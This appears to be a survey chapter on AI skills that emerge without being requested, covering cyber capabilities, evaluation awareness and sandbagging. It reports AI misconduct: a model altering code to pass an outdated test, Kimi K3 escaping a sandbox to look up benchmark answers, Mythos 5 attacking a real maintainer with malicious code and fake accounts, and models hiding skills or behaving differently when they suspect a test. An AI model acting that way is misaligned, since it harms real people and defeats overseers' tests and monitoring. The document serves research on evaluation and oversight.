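The gains were modest, and the shelter result is surprising because the hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills are too entangled with hide-and-seek to reuse easily, and that the better results came from reusing features, such as those for keeping track of places. Resetting the last layer of each network before fine-tuning may also have affected the results, because each agent had to relearn how its features should control its actions.

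They then tested agents saved at each of the six stages. On lock and return, scores rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On the two building tasks, agents from the running-and-chasing stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as later ones, so these two tasks would not have revealed tool use in the later agents, which did use tools in their own game. On object counting, agents from the first stage did much better than all the baselines, but later agents lost this ability, so the result of a single test can depend on when in training someone runs it.

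A transfer test can reveal a useful ability that the original game doesn't measure, but a poor result is weak evidence that an agent lacks a skill. A simpler check is to change the original game slightly. When Baker and colleagues added more hiders, ramps or boxes than the agents had seen in training, the hiders' scores declined only gradually, which suggests that their fort-building didn't depend on exact numbers of objects.

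### Office work and software engineering

A language-model agent acts by writing commands, such as opening a file or running a program, and reading the results. Developers train such agents by trial and error on tasks with a checkable outcome. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested whether such training helps in an unrelated field.

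The experiment started with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, and 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of which were software-engineering tasks. For each task, a program checked the agent's work against several criteria. Before this training, the model rarely finished a task, so it first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It then made eight attempts at each task in every round, and each attempt's reward was the fraction of criteria it met.

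| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon: long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4: calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: resolving issues in real software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The gain of 5.8 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro is a net figure, equal to about 42 more solutions on 731 tasks. Ritchie and colleagues examined 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, which implies that only the original model solved about 35 others. A split of 77 to 35 is unlikely to be chance, so the improvement looks real for this model, but it comes from a single training run.

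Their explanation is that long tasks of any kind exercise four habits: choosing the right immediate goal, gathering the relevant facts, keeping track of the original requirements, and checking the result. In one software task, the model had to make a program preserve certain line endings. The original model did this correctly, but then changed its code to pass an outdated test that expected the old behaviour. The trained model kept the correct version.

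Statistics from all 731 tasks fit this account. After training, the model ran a standard software test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added 112 lines on average, down from 416. It also reread less material. But the researchers derived the four habits from case studies, which cover only tasks that the trained model newly solved. The habits plausibly describe those successes, but they have not yet been tested on the roughly 35 tasks where the trained model did worse.

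During the imitation stage, the model may have copied habits from Kimi K2.6, such as checking its work, instead of developing them through practice. The before-and-after comparison covers both stages of training, so it can't separate their effects. Ritchie and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't vary the structure of the tasks, and that general persistence or better use of tools could explain some of the gain.

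The model could already solve a fifth of the software tasks before its office training, so the training improved its programming skill rather than creating it. Nobody had requested that improvement. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more reliable at applying what it already knew. A developer who retested the model only on office work would have missed the change.

### Claude Mythos Preview

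Much of the knowledge that makes a model better at software engineering also helps an attacker. Attacks on software usually involve finding a vulnerability, a flaw in the program, and then building an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something unauthorised. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had capabilities that could reshape cybersecurity, and the company restricted access to selected organisations.

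Anthropic's security researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, which emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." The news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. A developer could truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained a model to build exploits even if some of the model's programming tasks involved fixing security flaws, or its training text included articles about attacks.

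Outside tests confirm that Mythos Preview has the skill. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up over earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

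Epoch AI saw less evidence of a jump in the ability to find vulnerabilities. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the increase may be due as much to more searching as to the model's skill. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

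These gains were uneven, which is one reason to doubt that they were a by-product. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), which calls itself highly speculative and uses no inside information, argues that Anthropic probably trained the model directly on cyberattacks. The model improved dramatically at hacking, substantially at programming, and less at most other things. According to the essay, large jumps in one skill usually come from training aimed at that skill. Hacking would also suit such training, because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and Anthropic already had exercises it could use from its safety tests.

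General improvement can also produce an uneven jump. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and each of them has to work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the exploit in 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60% of attempts. A moderate gain in reliability therefore has a much larger effect on long tasks than on short ones. Exploits do involve several steps that depend on each other. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks. The pattern of scores is therefore compatible with both accounts of the training.

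### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

A developer can test whether security training caused the skill by removing that training and seeing what skill remains. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, including trial-and-error learning in hundreds of fields.

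As this training increased, so did the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the model's general training data and to security tasks among its trial-and-error exercises. The company planned to let anyone download the model and didn't want it to extend what the most capable attackers could do. It therefore removed the security material from both sources and kept the general programming tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

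Moonshot then compared versions on an in-house test. The model gets the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed vulnerability. It has three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
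|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without it | 81% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Allowing three attempts may hide some of the effect, because it gives a weaker model more chances to succeed. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, these scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 13%, 54% and 43%. By that estimate, the removal would have reduced the gain by more than a quarter, but most of it would have remained.

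Maier's claim that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose is doubtful for the 90.5% version, because its developers chose to include security tasks and reward success at them. The released version is a better example of a by-product skill, because Moonshot deliberately removed security from its training and the model still became much better at it. A likely reason is that general programming practice teaches most of the skills an exploit requires, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program crashes, and trying again after a failure.

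The comparison is limited evidence for this. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it keeps whatever K3 had learned about security. The filter may also have missed relevant material, because ordinary bug reports and software updates often describe security flaws without labeling them as such. The 81% score could come partly from general skill and partly from security lessons that remained in the data. Moonshot could test this by checking whether a stricter filter lowers the score further.

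The percentages also depend heavily on the test. K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, but when the American and British governments tested it on ExploitBench, it achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code, on none of the 41 tasks. The best proprietary models averaged 20, according to the news report *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that in the same evaluation K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A modest score at building exploits doesn't rule out escaping from a test environment, which Constantin reports K3 did in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

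### What outsiders can know about the training

Baker and colleagues published the rewards and the environment code for their hide-and-seek agents, so anyone can check that the agents had no reward for touching boxes. Outsiders can test what Mythos Preview does, but they can't check what Anthropic trained it on. The claim that its hacking skill was a by-product therefore rests largely on Anthropic's own statement, although this doesn't weaken the evidence that the model has the skill.

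The developer's word is some evidence, since Anthropic's staff know what was in the training. But "not explicitly trained" could describe many kinds of training, and a developer may prefer to present a dangerous ability as an unavoidable result of progress. Benchmark scores can't settle the question either, as the ten-step exploit shows.

Many skills fall between requested and unrequested. The Chinese developer Z.ai rewarded its model GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model also became much better at building exploits, which the company had not intended, and more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. If Z.ai had disclosed only that it trained the model on "security", outsiders could not have told which of the two skills it had rewarded.

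Skills can also come from another model's output, as they may have in the office study, where the researchers disclosed that they had used Kimi K2.6. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If that is true, K3 may have inherited skills from a model whose training data are also secret, and a list of K3's own training tasks would not reveal this.

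A comparison like Moonshot's is much more informative than a general assurance because it measures how much the security material contributed. Outsiders still depend on the company's description of what it removed, but they can ask how the filter worked and test the released model. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked to publish the same comparison. For Mythos Preview, this would mean training a second version without any security material or, if its training included none, publishing a list of the kinds of tasks used in training.

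Until then, the Kimi result makes Anthropic's account more plausible. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* argues that the main obstacle to matching the model is access to good cyberattack exercises. The released Kimi model rose from 33% to 81% after Moonshot had removed such exercises, so general training can produce a large part of this skill. Anthropic may still have used such exercises, but the result means that a developer of programming agents should test for hacking even if it has removed every security task it could find.

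## Recognition of tests and of the model's own situation

The results of testing an agent for hacking apply to real use only if the agent behaves the same way there, which is doubtful if it can tell when it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Claude 3 Opus showed an early sign of it when it remarked that someone might have planted a sentence about pizza toppings in its input as a test.

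### Self-knowledge, test recognition and behaviour

A model may have learned facts about itself, such as which company made it and when its training data end. It may also be able to distinguish tests from real use. It does not necessarily act on any of this, since it could recognise every test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of over 13,000 questions in seven categories that mostly cover self-knowledge. For some questions the model must give plain facts, and for others it must identify its own writing or predict its own output. In one category it must judge whether a short text comes from testing or from real use. All 16 models tested scored above chance, but even the best scored far below people in some categories. Models fine-tuned as assistants did better than their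 original versions on this dataset but not on general knowledge, so fine-tuning seems to teach models something specifically about themselves.

A model can start learning to recognise tests from ordinary training text. The internet contains published benchmarks, papers on how companies test models, and long arguments about whether models notice they are being tested. A model that recognises benchmark questions can predict these pages more easily.

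Developers later teach the model its identity by fine-tuning it on conversations in which an assistant gives its name and its maker. This can connect the model to everything in the earlier training text about an assistant of that name.

Trial-and-error training may strengthen test recognition further. The artificial tasks agents practise on may share oddities, such as invented company names or a folder holding exactly the files the task requires. An agent that works out what the automatic checker looks for can earn more reward. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's model o3 began to reason about the test itself during training aimed only at capabilities.

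A model's knowledge of its own name is a requested skill, because developers wrote examples to teach it. Recognising tests is normally a by-product, because developers don't specifically label or reward it. But a developer who rewards a model for pointing out that a scenario looks staged has requested part of the skill. At least one developer asks its model not to behave differently in tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong forum writer cheema (2026), quotes Anthropic's principles for Claude, under which Claude may mention that it suspects a test but should behave the same either way.

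### Out-of-context reasoning

In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws a conclusion from facts scattered through its training data, none of which appear in the prompt. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning language models on distances between known cities and a place called City 50337. One distance only puts the place somewhere on a circle, and it usually takes three to locate it, so no single training example identified it. The fine-tuned models could still say that City 50337 was Paris, with no distances in the prompt. The skill was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns.

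The same kind of reasoning can give a model knowledge about itself. For *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money, such as a choice between a certain small payment and a small chance of a much larger one. They trained one copy of the model to pick the riskier option and another to pick the safer one. Each training answer was a single letter, and no example described the pattern. In new conversations without any examples, they asked each copy to describe its attitude to risk in one word. The first typically answered "bold" and the second "cautious". In a related experiment, a copy trained to write code with security flaws stated that its code was insecure, although none of its training examples mentioned the flaws.

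These answers may not reflect self-knowledge, because training on risky choices could simply make words like "bold" more likely in any answer. But Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave one way by default and another when playing a named character, and the models could largely describe the two behaviors separately, which a general shift in vocabulary does not easily explain. The models' self-knowledge was still incomplete. Those that had learned a habit that appeared only after a particular cue could sometimes tell that they had such a habit, but they could not name the cue without further training.

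A model that has read about companies testing agents on fictional firms could suspect that a prompt about a fictional firm is a test, even if the prompt doesn't mention tests. Agents can also work out their situation from their surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, after removing some of the clues to the agent's situation. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

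### Sorting transcripts into tests and real use

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness. It showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, including public benchmarks, real user conversations, and records of agents at work, and asked whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. On agent transcripts alone, the highest AUC was 0.95.

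Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues updated the method with newer benchmarks and more varied examples of real use, for a total of 746 transcripts. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the output would go to a user or to someone scoring it. The transcript's score is the fraction of answers that point to an evaluation.

Their 12 models had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored highest:

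| Company | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, so the table can't separate the effect of size from that of newer training. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on size. They found that in four open model families, the information became easier to read from the models' features as size increased, and at a predictable rate.

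### When a model only recognises the style of a benchmark

A high AUC shows that a model can separate two sets of text, but the sets may differ in ways that have little to do with testing. A benchmark question is usually tidy and complete, while a real user may write "it broke again" and paste an error message. A model could separate most of these texts by neatness alone. It would then mistake a student's carefully typed homework question for a test, and miss a test that a researcher wrote casually.

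Transcript format is another cue. In the collection of Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 315 of the 413 test transcripts are chats and the rest show agents at work. Of the 333 real transcripts, 188 are chats. A rule that labels every chat a test and every agent transcript real would classify 76% of the tests correctly but misclassify 56% of the real transcripts, giving an AUC of 0.60. This is a more suitable baseline for the full collection than 0.5, although the models still score well above it.

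The writing style of the model in the transcript also affects how realistic a judge finds the conversation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge real conversations with each of the six. All six judges found the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Overall, the assistant's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none, since every conversation was real. Replacing up to nine of the last messages in a conversation with the judge's own did not remove the effect. If a collection takes its real conversations mostly from Claude, a judge can therefore score well by recognising how Claude writes. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the judge's own family of models, and offer a statistical correction for when there are too few.

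The wording of the questions can change the answer completely. On tasks from two benchmarks that imitate real work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, scoring at most 0.05, but it scored above 0.89 when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are defensible, because one of the benchmarks, a version of SWE-bench, consists of real issues that programmers wanted to resolve. Using one set of questions for every model lowered some AUCs by up to 0.08, so the researchers choose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts.

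Asking the question also puts the idea of a test into the prompt. This would distort the AUC if it mainly affected ambiguous conversations, but not if it raised every transcript's score by the same amount, because the ranking would stay the same. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the questions bring out the model's full ability and that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

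### Probes on features

Researchers can use a probe to check for test recognition without asking the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). One prompt in a pair might contain "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each layer, they subtracted the second prompt's features from the first's and averaged the differences across pairs, which gave a direction from tests to real use. A new prompt's score is how far its features lie along that direction.

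The pairs are well controlled because almost nothing else in them changes. The check on new prompts was less strict, because Heidari and colleagues compared real user messages with questions from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and these also differ in style and subject. Every model had at least one layer with an AUC above 0.7. Random directions did worse, so the result is not a general property of the features, but this control can't rule out a direction that tracks formal writing. In one model, Nemotron3-49B, the AUC at the prompt's last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in later ones. Early layers have combined little of the prompt, so a score that is high only there seems more likely to reflect a surface cue than an understanding of the situation.

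Heidari and colleagues also examined copies of two Olmo3 models saved at successive stages of training. The copies trained only to predict text already separated the two kinds of prompt. The separation improved after fine-tuning on example conversations, then stayed about the same through later stages. This is consistent with models learning the distinction from ordinary text and later training strengthening it, but the same doubt remains about whether the probe measures test recognition or style.

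### Statements about being tested

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators can count how often this text mentions a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collect earlier figures for this rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a test in up to a third of runs in one set of tests for scheming, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time.

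Heidari and colleagues found much lower rates in open models. They collected 3,000 answers per model to MASK questions and had GPT-5.4 grade each answer for signs of evaluation awareness. Depending on the model, between 0.17% and 6.1% of answers showed such signs. The rate for Olmo3-32B rose from 0.9% after the first stage of training to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Differences between these studies may reflect the tests as much as the models, since an elaborate story about a corrupt employer contains more details that could suggest a test than a short question does.

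Models did not tend to mention a test on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like. The rank correlation between probe scores and these mentions never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction correlated just as well. But the correlation could not have been high, because models rarely mentioned a test. If a model does so in 6.1% of its answers, perfect agreement with the probe would give a correlation of only about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, at 0.17%, the maximum is about 0.07.

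Heidari and colleagues got a clearer result by steering features towards the "test" end of the direction. Models then mentioned tests more often, which raised the average grade by between 0.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction can influence what models say. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite other experiments in which similar steering changed safety-related behaviour, which is stronger evidence that models use the information.

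Counting how often a model says it is being tested can also exaggerate its awareness. Some models say they are in a simulation even when real people are using them, so the rate on tests should be compared with the rate in real use. If a model says it is being tested in 40% of tests and 35% of real tasks, most of the 40% reflects a general tendency to say so rather than an ability to recognize tests.

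Anthropic now uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without writing that it does. According to cheema, an investigator with these tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge grades it from 1 to 10. A grade of 6 or more means that the tools link awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published document on the model's tests, reports grades of 6 or more for 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

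This measure comes closer than the others to showing that a model acts on what it recognises. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The 43% could include cases where a model declined to email an obviously fake address and cases where it behaved well only because it suspected a test. Comparing behaviour in the same scenarios with the awareness suppressed would help to distinguish these cases.

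### The replay of an attack on a real target

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious, it tried to plant malicious code in software that others rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

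During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attack depended on this mistake. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because it can only take in a limited amount of text. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a program without internet access generated realistic responses to the model's commands. In separate runs, they stopped and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

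With about four facts about the victim added to its prompt, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16 added, it attacked in every sample, so being able to state what the facts implied didn't change what it did. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples, though that is still a lot for such a plain order.

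Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked. As in the transcript studies, the size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

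Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A person who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would have allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

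### Lower attack rates in newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises, each with an allowed target and an outsider the model could attack instead. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
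|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5, because a more capable model might have got past the obstacles. Mythos 5 itself sometimes stopped only because it couldn't create an email account.

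Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the large fall from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models to better alignment, because the later models recognised the exercise much more often as an alignment test, a test of whether a model respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5's chain of thought raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. The later models had higher rates on both measures, and they may have held back because they respected the limits or because they suspected that somebody was checking.

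Results like these can overstate the danger if a model believes the victims are fake and attacks more than it would against real ones, or understate it if the model believes its own conduct is being tested and attacks less. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, which they were. Its 32% result is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks broke the limits of the exercise even if everyone in it was fake. Mythos 5 made such statements in fewer than 10% of runs.

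### Reasoning that leaves no text

Much of this evidence depends on reading what models write before they act, and that text may become less informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing any steps, and how well they can control what their written steps contain. Models that predict text better in the first stage of training are better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. Trial-and-error training and training on text from other models can increase control over the written steps. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

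Reasoning without written steps is a by-product skill if training rewarded only better prediction. It also makes a low rate of statements about tests harder to interpret. Mythos 5's 2% and 45% could differ because the later question prompted the model to think about the purpose for the first time, or because the model had often recognised the test without writing that down. If a future model mentions tests less often than its predecessor, it may be recognising fewer of them or just writing down less of its reasoning.

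## Fine-tuning as a test for skills that prompts do not reveal

Mythos 5 seldom wrote that it was in an alignment test until researchers asked it what the exercise was for. Ordinary skills also depend on the prompt, so a model that fails a test has failed only with the prompts researchers tried. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. This gap can be large. The UK AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

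Even the answer format can create a gap. All 12 fine-tuned models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) seemed to have become 3 percentage points worse at commonsense questions. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again but allowed only a letter as the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original model. But the letter-only format was useless for logic questions, where it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

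For these reasons, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, recommends that a score reflect what a model could do after plausible further improvement, including fine-tuning.

### Why a short training run can reveal a skill

A model trained on internet text has learned many ways to continue a prompt. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. If a model has eight such ways of responding, choosing between them takes only log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. One worked example may be enough to settle the choice, even if it doesn't explain how to add.

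Fine-tuning on enough sums would improve even a model that could not add. A higher score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that training revealed a skill, taught it, or only taught the model how to format its answers. To find out how well fine-tuning reveals skills, researchers need models with a hidden skill whose level they already know.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers could then use the password to measure how much skill was hidden from anyone without it.

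They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred examples. A likely reason is that a letter from A to D conveys at most two bits, while a program shows in detail what kind of answer is wanted.

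Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. Examples from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock them.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. When trained on answers from the weaker model Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden ability. This matters when a model is more skilled than the people testing it, because nobody can then write good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried trial-and-error training, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the skill in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

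*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with less demanding techniques. It tested them on password-locked models and on models with a stronger lock based on circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal features are disrupted whenever the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of model, but steering the features did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who had seen prompts work on multiple-choice questions would therefore have been wrong to rely on them for programming.

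### An auditing game with innocent models

Both of these studies started with models known to have hidden skills. An evaluator usually doesn't know whether a model has any, and has to avoid false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection under these conditions at UK AISI. (Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test.) One team prepared five models, two password-locked and three with no hidden skills, and a second team had to work out which were which. Without fine-tuning, the second team classified one of the five correctly.

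In the next phase, the second team could fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution by Claude Opus 4 and kept the version whose score rose most. This exposed Cedar, one of the locked models, whose gain on each test roughly matched how much it had been underperforming. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking puzzles, where the other locked model, Oak, was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

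Oak's password raised its score on those puzzles by only 13 points, so the gain from training greatly overstated how much skill the lock had hidden. Models with no hidden skills improved too. One of them gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team wrongly flagged it. Keeping the best of many versions probably added to such gains, since some versions score well by luck. The final count was two models out of five.

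Fine-tuning can teach a model the answer. In noughts and crosses, after training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time, whether or not they had been hiding any skill. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from that game.

Training the models not to refuse harmful requests mostly lowered their scores, although it had unlocked hidden skills in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*. Training on a different test unlocked Cedar's hidden skills but did almost nothing for Oak. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak on only one. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the test's own task to remove concealment, but they found that it detects concealment much less reliably.

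### Separating revealing from teaching

One solution is to train on examples that cannot contain the answers to the test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this for unlearning, which is training meant to delete knowledge from a model. They applied unlearning to facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of all these facts and tested it on the rest. The model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Retraining could not have taught the model the test facts, so most of the "deleted" knowledge must still have been in the model.

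They tested this reasoning with invented birthdays that a model had never seen. Training on some of them raised its accuracy on the others to at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after unlearning.

This design is hard to apply to skills, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Unlike learning a date, which doesn't help with other dates, practice on one programming problem helps with the next.

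Another approach is to intervene without any training examples. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been prompted to answer badly. They switched off the small share of attention heads whose links to related heads had weakened most compared with honest answering. In all four models, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads did on average. The intervention could hardly have taught the models correct answers, because it didn't show them any. But to choose the heads, the researchers needed a prompt that already made each model answer honestly, which an evaluator looking for an unknown skill doesn't have.

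Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much a model learns during fine-tuning. Their measure builds on the description length used with probes: the researcher counts the bits needed to send each correct answer just before the model trains on it. The excess description length (EDL) of n examples is

EDL = (total bits for the n answers) − n × (average bits per new answer for the finished model)

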